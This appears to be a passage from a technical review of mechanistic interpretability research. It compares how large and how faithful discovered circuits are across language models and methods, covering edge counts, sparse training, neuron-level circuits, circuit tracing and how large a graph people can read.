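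Another team scored whole paths from input to output instead of single edges. On IOI, this worked as well as any other method in GPT-2 Small, with a CMD of 0.02, but in Qwen the CMD was 0.57, not much better than the 0.72 of random circuits. In *MIB*, measuring each edge's effect directly gives a similar split, with 0.02 for GPT-2 Small and 0.49 for Qwen. With either method alone, how concentrated the task is would appear to change dramatically between GPT-2 Small, with 124 million parameters, and Qwen, with half a billion, but EAP-IG shows no such change.

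The CPR scores are even harder to relate to circuit size. For EAP-IG on IOI, Arad and colleagues list 1.85 for GPT-2 Small, 1.63 for Qwen, 3.20 for Gemma and 2.08 for Llama. All are well above 1, so the circuits give the right name a much larger advantage over the wrong one than the full models do. These can't be the circuits that scored 0.01 to 0.04 on CMD, because a curve with an average height of 1.85 is at least 0.85 away from 1 on average. A high CPR shows that a method can find edges that help with the task, but it doesn't show that a small set of edges reproduces the model.

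### Equal numbers of edges in the Pythia models

Makou and colleagues compared ACDC and EAP-IG circuits in the Pythia models, giving EAP-IG as many edges as ACDC kept. In their main task, the prompt contains a series of unrelated words followed by the first five again, and the model has to produce the word that originally came next. In the models above 160 million parameters, ACDC's circuits recovered 79% to 99% of the full model's accuracy, while EAP-IG's recovered only 2% to 15%.

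Makou and colleagues point out that EAP-IG ranks each edge separately, so the top edges may not connect into a working circuit. Using accuracy as the measure probably widens the gap. A prompt counts as correct only if the right word scores higher than every other word in the vocabulary, so a circuit can recover much of the model's preference for that word and still get most prompts wrong. Accuracy can therefore stay near zero while many edges are added and then rise sharply, whereas logit difference would start rising earlier.

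The result is further evidence that EAP-IG may need thousands of edges in Llama or Qwen as much because of how it ranks edges as because of the model itself.

Each ACDC circuit size is also a single point on the curve of faithfulness against edge count, and the points differ in faithfulness. Makou and colleagues tried 11 thresholds per model and chose one that balanced size against KL divergence. Pythia-410m and Pythia-1.4b have identical graphs, but the chosen circuit has about 3,500 edges and a KL divergence of 0.29 in the smaller model, compared with 2,100 edges and 0.50 in the larger. The larger model's circuit is therefore smaller but also less faithful. Moving to the next threshold up or down changes the number of edges by a factor of two or three, which is more than the difference between the two models, so the larger model could have the larger circuit at equal KL divergence.

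### Curves for GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B

*Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) comes closer to a comparison across sizes. It uses EAP-IG on the same tasks in three models and plots faithfulness from 0.1% to 100% of the edges. Its main question is whether one task can involve several mechanisms, so it gives most results at a single size, 5% of the edges. The table lists some of these results for circuits tested on the same kind of prompt used to find them. In the sequence task, the model must continue a repeating list of names.

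| Task | GPT-2 Small (1,625 edges) | Qwen2.5-7B (about 46,800 edges) | Llama-3.1-8B (about 79,600 edges) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI with two names | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| IOI with three names | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| IOI with letters for names | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Repeating sequence, easiest version | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Repeating sequence, hardest version | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.89 |

On the easiest sequence task, GPT-2 Small and Llama reach the same faithfulness with the same fraction of their edges, although Llama's circuit has 49 times as many. Taken alone, this would suggest that circuits grow in proportion to the graph. On IOI, Llama's circuit is more faithful than GPT-2 Small's when each keeps 5% of edges, which suggests that Llama could match GPT-2 Small with a smaller fraction.

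We can't tell which reading is right without the rest of the curve. If Llama's curve had already levelled off at 1%, it would be about as high at 5%, and the true difference in edges would be much smaller than 49-fold. Another experiment by Rai and colleagues suggests that 5% can be well past the point where the curve levels off. They searched for one Llama circuit using an equal mix of arithmetic prompts and "entity binding" prompts, which require the model to recall which object is in which box. At 5% of the edges, this circuit scored 0.92 on arithmetic, the same as a circuit found with arithmetic prompts alone. Only 43% of its edges, about 34,000, were also in the arithmetic circuit. Almost all the rest came from the entity-binding circuit, which scores just 0.12 on arithmetic by itself. More than half of the arithmetic circuit's 79,600 edges therefore seem unnecessary for a score of 0.92.

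Faithfulness also depends on the method used to find the circuit. For two-name IOI in GPT-2 Small, at 5% of the edges, faithfulness is 0.07 with EAP, 0.73 with EAP-IG and 0.94 with direct measurement of each edge. That range is far wider than the gap between GPT-2 Small and Llama under EAP-IG. The prompts used in the search also affect faithfulness. A GPT-2 Small circuit found only with prompts that name the repeated person first scores 0.85 on the mixed two-name prompts, compared with 0.73 for the circuit found with the mixed prompts.

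### The comparison that is still missing

The existing curves moderately support the claim that, at a fixed fraction of the edges, EAP-IG circuits are often about as faithful in large models as in GPT-2 Small, and somewhat more faithful on IOI. They don't establish how the number of edges needed to reach a given level of faithfulness changes with model size. An EAP-IG curve can greatly overstate that number. Wu and Barez's single-prompt circuits, with 5,000 edges, matched the faithfulness of EAP-IG circuits with more than 300,000.

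Replotting the published curves by edge count would only partly help. The circuit sizes tested in *MIB* and by Rai and colleagues start at 0.1% of edges, which is 1,593 edges in Llama-3.1-8B. That many edges is already about 5% of the graph in GPT-2 Small, where Elimadi's IOI curve passes 85% faithfulness before 1,000 edges. There are therefore no measurements of Llama at the edge counts where the GPT-2 Small circuit becomes able to do the task.

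A direct test would use one task that all the models do well, such as IOI, with the same sentence templates and the same kind of corrupted prompt. The prompts must match closely because a circuit can fail on a variation of its task. In Llama, the two-name circuit scores 0.57 on prompts with three names, while a circuit found for those prompts scores 0.98. The researcher would then measure each model at the same edge counts, starting from a few dozen and keeping each count well under twice the previous one, and record the circuit size needed to reach several faithfulness targets, such as 70%, 80%, 90% and 95%.

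If the Llama-3.1-8B circuit had the same number of edges as the GPT-2 Small circuit at the same faithfulness target, the task would take no more connections in the larger model. If it had about 7 times as many, circuit size would have grown in proportion to the number of heads and MLP blocks. If it had 49 times as many, circuit size would have grown in proportion to the number of edges in the full graph, and the circuit would be the same fraction of the graph in both models. Adding Pythia-410m and Pythia-1.4b would show how circuit size changes when a model gets wider but its graph stays the same.

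Measuring faithfulness at many circuit sizes would take little compute with attribution patching, because the same ranking of edges works for every size and each extra point only takes another test run. Edge Pruning needs a new search for each point, but it would still be worth running on the smaller models to check whether EAP-IG overstates circuit size by a similar factor in each.

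## Smaller circuits from changing the model or the unit that is counted

All the circuits discussed so far come from searches of ordinary models. Researchers can also lower the count by training a model to use fewer connections, which changes the circuit itself. Or they can count different units, such as single neurons instead of whole MLP blocks, which changes only how they describe the circuit.

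### Training with most weights at zero

In an ordinary transformer, almost every weight is nonzero, so each neuron reads from and writes to every channel of the residual stream. (A channel is one of the numbers the stream holds for each token.) In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained models in which each neuron can use only a few channels. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept all the weights at the start and reduced the number they kept over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

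Most of these models have eight layers, and they were trained only on Python code. Gao and colleagues tested them on 20 tasks that each have two possible answers, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark.

Their graph is much finer than those in earlier sections. A node is one neuron, one channel that a block reads or writes, or one number in a head's query, key or value. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. A neuron that reads one channel and writes to one channel therefore forms a circuit of three nodes and two edges.

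The pruning method finds a circuit by giving each node a mask and using gradient descent to keep both the task loss and the number of nodes low. A removed node is set to its average value over the training data. The standard target is a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense one that had the same pretraining loss on Python code. Averaged over the tasks, the sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as the dense model's, and the ratio was similar at every task loss they tried.

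The counting rule may account for part of this difference. The search removes nodes rather than individual edges, so a circuit includes every nonzero weight between the nodes it keeps. In a dense model, ten channels feeding ten neurons count as 100 edges, even if most of those weights hardly matter. A search that removed edges one at a time might shrink the dense model's circuits more. Gao and colleagues agree that pruning edges directly would be better.

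Their test does, however, make circuits larger than a test with corrupted prompts would. In one task, the model has to track whether a variable is a set or a string. The two prompts in each pair use the same variable name, so a corrupted prompt would supply the name, and the circuit could leave out the parts that carry it. Their test uses average values instead, so the circuit has to include those parts. In early experiments, Gao and colleagues found it much easier to get good scores with corrupted prompts, but the resulting circuits were less satisfying as explanations.

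Fractional size is a poor measure of progress here because setting a weight to zero also removes an edge from the whole graph. If a circuit and its graph both shrink sixteenfold, the fraction stays the same even though a person has far less to inspect.

### A circuit with nine edges

Gao and colleagues describe one circuit in full, the one that closes a string. It has 12 nodes and 9 edges and does the task almost perfectly. The prompt contains either an opening bracket with a double quotation mark or one with a single quotation mark, and the model has to choose the matching close. The circuit works as follows:

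1. At the opening token, two neurons in the first MLP block write to two channels of the residual stream. Channel 985 becomes positive for either kind of quotation mark, so it marks where the string begins. Channel 460 becomes positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. At the last token, a head in a later layer has to find the opening mark. Its query is a positive constant and its key comes from channel 985, so it attends to the token where that channel is high.
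3. The head takes its value from channel 460 and copies it to the last token. A positive value favours a double quotation mark and a negative value favours a single one.

The two neurons, the query-key channel and the value channel have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Because there are so few edges, Gao and colleagues are optimistic that a person could find this circuit by reading the weights, without any examples of the task.

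The simplified diagram of their circuit for closing nested lists is even smaller, with 7 nodes and 4 edges. One head averages a signal for open brackets over the whole text to measure nesting depth, and a second head checks whether the depth is high enough for a double closing bracket. But the six channels involved have 283 edges to the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues also left out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, with another 1,217 edges, and rescaled two of the remaining nodes to make up for redundant parts they had removed. The count of four edges therefore describes a circuit simplified by hand and is not comparable with the raw output of a search.

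### Larger sparse models can have smaller circuits

Sparsity reduces a model's capability. If the total number of weights stays the same, keeping fewer of them nonzero gives smaller circuits but a higher pretraining loss.

A wider model improves this trade-off. When Gao and colleagues increased the total number of weights but kept the number of nonzero weights fixed, the circuits got smaller and the pretraining loss fell. The larger model has more possible positions for its nonzero weights and fewer of them per neuron. Because the number of nonzero weights is fixed, the fraction of them in a circuit falls by the same factor as the circuit's edge count.

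This has worked only on a small scale. Gao and colleagues report that going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable is still difficult. Training on more text doesn't solve this, because it lowers the pretraining loss but generally makes the circuits larger.

Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar capability. Graphics processors do most of their arithmetic in units that multiply solid blocks of numbers. On an H100, these units are about 16 times as fast as the rest of the chip, but scattered zeros usually keep a program from using them efficiently. Gao and colleagues expect better software to help somewhat but think that models of this kind will never be as efficient as dense ones.

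### Removing attention links from an existing model

In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) trained finished models further to use fewer attention links, rather than training sparse models from scratch. Each link connects one token to another within a single head, so it is a different unit from the edges in Edge Pruning, which connect components.

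In ordinary attention, every token gives at least a tiny weight to every earlier token. Draye and colleagues add a gate that can set a weight to exactly zero. For tokens i and j, the gate A_ij is 1 with probability σ(q_i · k_j) and 0 otherwise, where q_i is the query, k_j is the key and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The head's output becomes

[A ⊙ softmax(QKᵀ/√d)]V,

which is ordinary attention with some of the weights removed. Because the rest of the formula is unchanged, the original model's weights still fit.

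Training minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the prediction loss below a target close to the original model's loss. A multiplier automatically increases the pressure to close gates when the loss is below the target and reduces it when the loss is above.

| | GPT-2 Small | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of the original model | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target loss | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Length of training texts | 64 tokens | 512 tokens |
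| Links still active | 0.22% | 0.44% |
| Training time on one H100 | 7 days | 14 days |

The final losses were within 0.01 of the targets, and the sparse version of OLMo-7B largely kept its scores on standard benchmarks.

The percentages are similar for the two models, but a head in the sparse GPT-2 uses about 5 links per text on average, while one in the sparse OLMo uses about 580. Most of this difference comes from the length of the text. A head can link each token to itself and to every earlier token, which makes 2,080 possible links in the 64-token texts used for GPT-2 and 131,328 in the 512-token texts used for OLMo.

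To measure circuits, Draye and colleagues corrupted each head or link individually, ranked them by the effect on the logit difference, and kept as many as they needed to preserve 90% of that difference. They tested GPT-2 on IOI and Greater-Than, and OLMo-7B on longer IOI prompts and on filling in an argument name in a function's documentation. Across these tasks, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links than the originals.

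The reduction was larger in one example where GPT-2 had to continue a repeated series of letters. The original model needed 61 of its 144 heads, or 42%, and the sparse model needed 9, or 6%. In most of those nine heads, each token clearly attended to one earlier token at a fixed distance.

Part of the reduction may come from how components are ranked, as with Elimadi's adversarially trained models. Ranking components one at a time underrates heads that can replace each other, and the penalty on links may have removed these backup heads. If so, the smallest possible circuit may have shrunk less than the measured one.

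### Counting heads and neurons

The remaining work leaves the model unchanged and counts different units. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* puts masks on whole attention and MLP blocks, heads, and single neurons, and adjusts them all in one search. Removing a block also removes everything inside it. Removed parts take their values from a corrupted prompt, as in Edge Pruning.

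On IOI in GPT-2 Small, the search kept 6 of 12 MLP blocks, or 50%. Inside those blocks it kept 9,735 neurons, or 26% of all the MLP neurons in the model. Counting neurons instead of blocks therefore gives a lower fraction but a higher count for the same circuit.

Counting edges instead of nodes can also change which method produces the smaller circuit. The node-based circuit has 34 heads and 6 MLP blocks, while the Edge Pruning circuit from the same study has 82 heads and all 12 MLP blocks. But the node-based circuit has about 2,040 edges if every remaining node connects to every later one, compared with about 1,700 for Edge Pruning. The node-based circuit is also less faithful, with a KL divergence of 0.47 against 0.17. In another run, pruning the edges between the remaining nodes cut the number of edges to about 940, with an accuracy of 96%.

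The next table adds up the study's layer-by-layer results for IOI and gendered pronouns in four models.

| Task | Model | Heads kept | MLP neurons kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 Small | 34 of 144 (24%) | 9,735 of 36,864 (26%) |
| IOI | Llama 3.2 1B | 58 of 512 (11%) | 23,193 of 131,072 (18%) |
| IOI | GPT-2 XL | 260 of 1,200 (22%) | 83,706 of 307,200 (27%) |
| IOI | Llama 3.1 8B | 92 of 1,024 (9%) | 93,803 of 458,752 (20%) |
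| Pronouns | GPT-2 Small | 32 of 144 (22%) | 3,291 of 36,864 (9%) |
| Pronouns | Llama 3.2 1B | 32 of 512 (6%) | 25,320 of 131,072 (19%) |
| Pronouns | GPT-2 XL | 64 of 1,200 (5%) | 20,213 of 307,200 (7%) |
| Pronouns | Llama 3.1 8B | 56 of 1,024 (5%) | 87,728 of 458,752 (19%) |

From GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 8B, the number of attention heads in the circuit rises on both tasks while their share falls, as the common summary would predict. MLP neurons follow the same pattern on IOI, but on the pronoun task their count grows 27-fold and their share rises from 9% to 19%. Circuit size also does not depend on model size alone, since on IOI GPT-2 XL keeps almost three times as many heads as Llama 3.1 8B, which has five times as many parameters.

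These circuits weren't pruned to a common faithfulness target. The researchers chose the strength of the sparsity penalty separately for each task and model, so some differences may come from that choice. On Greater-Than, for example, the circuit grows from 9 heads in GPT-2 Small to 100 in GPT-2 XL, but its KL divergence falls from 0.048 to 0.005, so the larger circuit matches its model much more closely. The 100 heads are all 25 heads in each of four layers, which suggests that the search removed whole blocks and then hardly pruned inside the ones it kept. With a stronger penalty, the search might have found a much smaller circuit.

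### Circuits of single neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found far smaller sets of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. About 200 MLP neurons were enough for almost perfect faithfulness on subject-verb agreement.

Arora and colleagues found smaller circuits by changing both the unit they counted and how they ranked units. Each MLP block in this model computes 14,336 internal values and mixes them into 4,096 outputs. Many earlier studies treated the outputs as the neurons. Using the internal values instead gave circuits about 100 times smaller. They suggest this is because the block applies its nonlinear function to each internal value separately, which encourages individual values to take on distinct roles, while the mixed outputs lack this property.

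They replaced integrated gradients with RelP for the ranking. RelP treats the model's nonlinear steps as fixed multipliers when it computes gradients, and halves the gradient where two signals multiply, much like the correction in GIM. It needs one backward pass, compared with ten for their version of integrated gradients. With RelP, circuits of neurons became about as small as circuits of features from sparse autoencoders, so researchers may not need to train a separate network to get small circuits.

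Arora and colleagues count the same neuron at two token positions as two nodes. A six-token prompt therefore has about 2.75 million such nodes, and 200 of them are about 0.007% of the total.

The circuit found by Arora and colleagues has about 400 times fewer neurons than the 87,728 to 93,803 in the table above, although both results come from versions of the same model. The two results differ in both the task and the rules for finding a circuit. Arora and colleagues rank only MLP neurons and leave the attention heads running, so the heads that carry information from the subject to the verb don't add to the circuit's size. The node-pruning search has to choose heads and neurons together. Arora and colleagues also set the neurons outside the circuit to their average values, while the node-pruning search uses corrupted values. Without a test of both methods on the same task under the same rules,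 it is impossible to tell how much of the gap comes from the task.

Starting from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges between neurons, 10% of the candidates, to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%. That is almost 100 times as many edges as in the CodeLlama-13B circuit. But on a six-token prompt, there are about 2.1 trillion pairs in which one neuron could affect another in a later layer. The 100,000 edges are about 0.000005% of those pairs, a fraction more than 5,000 times smaller than CodeLlama's 0.027%. The tasks and units differ, so this comparison doesn't show which model has the simpler mechanism. It does show that a circuit can be a tiny fraction of a model and still have many edges to inspect.

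A circuit for a single question can be smaller. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Arora and colleagues kept every neuron whose attribution score was at least 0.5% of the total for the top five next tokens, which gave 257 neurons. They then picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". The count of 257 depends on the threshold and does not measure how many neurons the model needs to answer the question.

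Learned features raise the same problem with the denominator. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (Uddin, Alam and Pasha, 2026) reports circuits of 49 to 347 features for modular arithmetic, with about 91% of the full model's accuracy. The study covers models of up to 70 billion parameters, but the number of features grows with the model, from 6,144 per layer in GPT-2 Small to 65,536 in Llama-70B. Llama-70B has 71 times as many features over all layers, so a circuit of the same size would be a 71 times smaller fraction of the total. The features also leave 15% to 20% of the variance in the model's activity unexplained and don't cover attention heads.

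### What carries over to ordinary large models

The 16-fold reduction from weight-sparse training doesn't apply to a model already trained with dense weights. A dense 7-billion-parameter model has at least 70 times as many nonzero weights as the largest sparse models that have stayed interpretable, and a sparse replacement would take hundreds of times as much compute to train.

Mechanisms found in sparse models may carry over to dense models even if the circuit sizes do not. Since the nested-list circuit averages over the whole text, Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. This happened in both the full sparse model and dense models of similar capability, though other mechanisms could cause the same mistake.

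Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside a four-layer dense one, with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's. When they changed the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write a single mark in place of a double one. A similar test on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These tests show that some channels have counterparts in the dense model, but they don't measure how many edges the dense model uses. Gao and colleagues suggest saving computation by training bridged models only on a narrow but important kind of text, such as examples of deception.

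Sparse attention is much closer to practical use, since two weeks of further training on one GPU were enough for a 7-billion-parameter model. However, this training changes how the model works. In GPT-2, Draye and colleagues found that only 40% to 50% of the most important heads for IOI and Greater-Than were the same before and after. For individual links, the overlap was 5% to 10%, compared with 2% to 5% for randomly matched heads. A small circuit in the sparse model is therefore weak evidence about the original model. It is more useful to someone willing to deploy the sparse version, which for OLMo-7B has a loss about 0.04 higher.

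Neuron-level methods already work on unmodified models with 8 billion parameters, so their results apply to the models people use. However, the small counts come from simple tasks and exclude attention heads. Arora and colleagues consider even their own circuits too large for a person to interpret easily, and propose grouping neurons and describing the groups automatically.

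## What people have managed to understand from circuits of different sizes

The hand-made IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small and the instruction circuit in CodeLlama-13B both have 1,041 edges. Researchers can explain the IOI circuit in a few sentences, but they have explained only a small piece of how CodeLlama evaluates Boolean expressions. The better-understood circuit is also the larger fraction of its model, at 3.2% compared with 0.027%. So neither edge count nor fraction alone is a good predictor of how well people will understand a circuit.

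### Attempts to explain a circuit

Wang and colleagues explained the IOI circuit by sorting its 26 attention heads into a few roles. Some heads detect the repeated name, S-inhibition heads steer the name-mover heads away from it, and others act as backups or lower the score of the correct name. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) counts this among the first cases in which researchers almost fully reverse-engineered a behaviour of a language model. But the 26 heads reproduce only 14% of the model's errors.

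Wang and colleagues worked out what the heads do while they were building the circuit. Edge Pruning returns a list of edges that preserve the output, and someone has to work out afterwards what those edges do. Bhaskar and colleagues tried to do this for the few-shot circuit in CodeLlama-13B, which has 1,464 edges. They found the whole circuit too unwieldy to draw and looked at one densely connected region.

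Researchers explained a pair of attention heads that process Boolean expressions such as "True or False". A head in layer 8 attends from the operator ("or") back to the value before it. A head in layer 10 attends from the second value back to the operator and reads what the layer-8 head wrote there. This gives the layer-10 head access to both values and the operator, so the pair could compute the value of the expression.

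The same attention pattern appears when the first value is a long expression in brackets, with the layer-8 head attending to the closing bracket. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that the model predicts the expression's value, carries on with the next step and checks the prediction later. This would let it do steps in parallel that a person would do one after another. They have not tested the idea with interventions.

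Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, studied how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model, answers multiple-choice questions. They focused on how the model finds the letter of the right answer, not on how it recalls facts. The ability to find the letter depends on model size. When the models had to give the letter, Chinchilla was right 68% of the time and a 7-billion-parameter version 26%, about the same as guessing.

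Lieberum and colleagues measured how much each component directly raises the logit of the correct letter relative to the other letters. Of the model's 5,200 heads and MLP blocks, 45 (32 heads and 13 MLP blocks) account for 80% of the total positive effect. The researchers then ran the model on one question but replaced the outputs of these 45 components with their outputs from another question. The model mostly gave the other question's correct letter.

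The 32 heads fall into four groups, though the boundaries between them are not sharp. "Correct letter" heads attend to the letter of the right answer, "single letter" heads mostly attend to one fixed letter, and "uniform" heads attend to all four letters about equally. "Amplification" heads seem to strengthen information already in the residual stream.

Lieberum and colleagues studied the correct letter heads most closely. They could compress the heads' queries and keys to three dimensions without hurting performance on ordinary questions. They guessed that these dimensions encode an item's place in a list, such as "second item", and tested this by changing the prompts. Changing the separators between the answers had little effect, which fits their guess. But when they replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters, the compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the performance,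 measured by loss. The heads therefore seem to respond partly to an item's position and partly to the particular letters.

When they tried to describe these heads in pseudocode, they had to choose between a description that was easy to follow and one that was accurate. They also had only preliminary evidence about the parts of the circuit that feed the 45 components.

Wu and Barez tried to interpret a much smaller circuit, with 100 edges, that they found in GPT-2 Small for the prompt "The doctor said that". The model strongly prefers "he" to "she" as the next word. They used sparse autoencoders to find the most active features at each node, up to 30 per node, and read a short description of each. Early nodes mainly carry features related to doctors and medicine, and features related to men become more prominent from the middle layers onwards.

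This account doesn't explain where one MLP block's feature related to women comes from, because Wu and Barez found no such feature in either of the two nodes that feed the block. The circuit may omit an important edge, or the feature descriptions may be wrong.

| Circuit | Size | Fraction of model | What researchers explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 Small (Wang and colleagues) | 26 heads, or 1,041 edges | 3.2% of edges | The role of each group of heads |
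| Boolean expressions, CodeLlama-13B (Bhaskar and colleagues) | 1,464 edges | 0.038% of edges | Two heads, plus an untested hypothesis |
| Multiple choice, Chinchilla 70B (Lieberum and colleagues) | 45 heads and MLP blocks | 0.9% of nodes | Four groups of heads, one of them studied in detail and partly explained |
| "The doctor said that", GPT-2 Small (Wu and Barez) | 100 edges | 0.3% of edges | The topics most nodes carry, with a gap |

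The table doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the tasks differ and some teams put much more effort into interpretation than others. But it shows that a small circuit can be hard to explain. The weight-sparse model's nine-edge circuit for closing strings is easier to explain partly because its individual channels have clear meanings, which whole heads and MLP blocks often lack.

### How circuit tracing condenses a graph

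Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed a way to condense much larger graphs before people read them. The team, at the AI company Anthropic, applied it to a small 18-layer model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku. It works as follows:

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder, a separate network that imitates the model's MLP blocks using features that are mostly inactive on any given text.
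2. For one prompt, draw an edge from each active feature to every later feature it directly affects. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges.
3. Remove the nodes and edges with little influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by only 20%.
4. Group features that play the same part in this prompt into "supernodes".

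After the third step, a graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, which Ameisen and colleagues consider too much to interpret at once. They built an interactive viewer that lets a researcher follow one path at a time and look up features as needed.

One of their prompts is "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". Three features respond to the word "Digital" in different contexts and with different capitalisation. Only the word's first letter matters for this prompt, so the researchers combined the three features into one supernode. The final diagram has three main paths, which run from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote each word's first letter, and then to "DAG".

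The pruned graph can have more than ten times as many edges as either CodeLlama circuit, yet a person can follow the final diagram. The number of edges therefore matters less when the nodes have meaningful labels and many of them can be merged. But the diagram is incomplete. It shows almost no influence from "National", probably because the word mainly affects the model's attention patterns, which the method takes as given and does not explain.

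Wu and Barez consider the lack of such a step a limitation of their work. They say circuits with hundreds or thousands of edges, which researchers normally call small, are hard for people to inspect.

### How large a graph people can read

Experiments give a rough idea of when a network diagram becomes too large to read. Yoghourdjian, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Scalability of Network Visualisation from a Cognitive Load Perspective*, asked 22 people with a background in computer science to find the shortest path between two highlighted nodes. The diagrams had 25 to 175 nodes, with two, four or six edges per node. The table shows the size at which participants began to give a wrong answer or be unsure more than half the time.

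| Edges per node | Nodes | Total edges |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 200 |
| 4 | 75 | 300 |
| 6 | 50 | 300 |

Participants did about as well as guessing would on drawings with six edges per node and at least 75 nodes. The largest of these drawings had 1,050 edges, almost the same number as the instruction circuit in CodeLlama-13B.

Yoghourdjian and colleagues also recorded brain activity and pupil size. Most of these signs of mental effort increased with difficulty up to a point and then fell, perhaps because people gave up. The overall size and clutter of a drawing generally affected difficulty more than properties of the shortest path, such as its length. If this also holds for circuits, extra edges from an imprecise search make an explanation harder to find even when the important path is short.

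These limits do not transfer directly to circuits. The participants saw static drawings and could not highlight a node's neighbours, as researchers can in an interactive viewer. They also spent seconds or minutes on each drawing, while someone studying a circuit may spend weeks. Circuits also have an order that these drawings lacked, because information flows from earlier layers to later ones. But explaining a circuit takes more than finding a path, because the reader also has to work out what each component does with the information it receives.

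The figure of 200 to 300 edges is therefore best treated as a rough limit for a single static picture, not as a limit on understanding. *Exploring the Limits of Complexity* (2018), a survey of graph-reading experiments, offers little further evidence to refine it. The survey found that researchers rarely test the limits of such diagrams directly and instead choose sizes they assume people can handle.

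### The case for each number

The number of edges in a circuit limits how much someone has to read. If explaining an edge took ten minutes, 390 edges would take 65 hours and 1,041 edges about 174 hours. The size of the rest of the model would not change these times, just as participants in the drawing experiment did not need to know whether a drawing was part of a larger network.

The fraction is better evidence than the count of how concentrated a behaviour is. CodeLlama-13B still evaluated 79% of the Boolean expressions correctly when 99.97% of its edges carried content from a corrupted prompt. If researchers had corrupted only half of the edges, the same accuracy would have been much weaker evidence of where the model does the task. The fraction is also convenient for comparing search methods on one model, where it ranks circuits in the same order as the count.

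A circuit that makes up a small fraction of a model may not be specific to its task. Li and Subramani studied circuits of heads and MLP blocks for six tasks in five models. They used EAP-IG to select the top 10% of components for each prompt, then kept those selected for at least half of a task's prompts. On average, switching off a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than switching off another task's circuit.

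One reason is that the circuits overlap. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks share 17 components, 14 of which are MLP blocks. These blocks may do work that almost any task needs. Circuits of edges could be more specific to each task, because two tasks can use different connections between the same components, but Li and Subramani did not test this.

Wu and Barez tested whether their circuits are necessary by keeping only the edges outside each circuit. These edges performed badly, which suggests that the circuits contain something essential. However, they performed about as badly when the original circuit was unfaithful, so the test does not distinguish faithful circuits from unfaithful ones.

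One can also combine the two numbers by asking how much information it takes to specify a circuit. The calculation below is a simple estimate and does not come from any of these studies. The number of ways to choose k edges from N is at most (eN/k)^k, where e is about 2.718. Identifying one particular choice therefore takes about

k log₂(eN/k) bits.

The formula overestimates the exact number by less than ten bits for both the 390-edge circuit in GPT-2 Small and the 1,041-edge circuit in CodeLlama-13B.

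| Circuit | Edges (k) | Possible edges (N) | Bits per edge | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, IOI, Edge Pruning | 390 | 32,491 | 7.8 | about 3,050 |
| GPT-2 Small, IOI, found by hand | 1,041 | 32,491 | 6.4 | about 6,670 |
| CodeLlama-13B, instruction | 1,041 | 3,872,820 | 13.3 | about 13,850 |

The total number of bits grows almost linearly with the edge count k but depends on the fraction k/N only through a logarithm. Doubling the 390 edges to 780 would raise the total by 74%, while doubling the number of possible edges would add one bit per edge, or 13%. The two circuits with 1,041 edges come from graphs that differ in size by a factor of 119, but the CodeLlama circuit takes only about twice as many bits as the other.

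If two circuits have the same number of edges, the one from the larger model is slightly harder to specify, because there are more edges to choose from. CodeLlama's circuit is therefore slightly harder to specify than an equally large circuit in GPT-2 Small, even though it is a smaller fraction of its model.

The calculation covers only which edges belong to the circuit, not what they carry or what the components do. By the same formula, listing Chinchilla's 45 components takes about 370 bits, but explaining even one group of its heads took detailed experiments. The count is still the better guide of the two for understanding a circuit, because every edge may need explaining. Neither number indicates how hard each edge will be to explain.

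### Counting roles instead of edges

A third option is to count the distinct roles left after grouping similar components. Suppose a circuit has three roles in sequence, and every head in one role connects to every head in the next. The circuit has 8 edges with two heads per role and 200 with ten, but a diagram of the roles has two arrows in both cases. If larger models mostly add more heads with the same roles, the effort needed to understand a circuit could grow much more slowly than its edge count.

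Describing the hand-made IOI circuit takes 6,670 bits if each edge is listed separately, but about 370 if its components are sorted into eight groups, with the MLP blocks as one group. Picking out the 26 heads takes about 100 bits, assigning the heads to groups takes 78, and specifying which groups connect through queries, keys or values takes at most 192.

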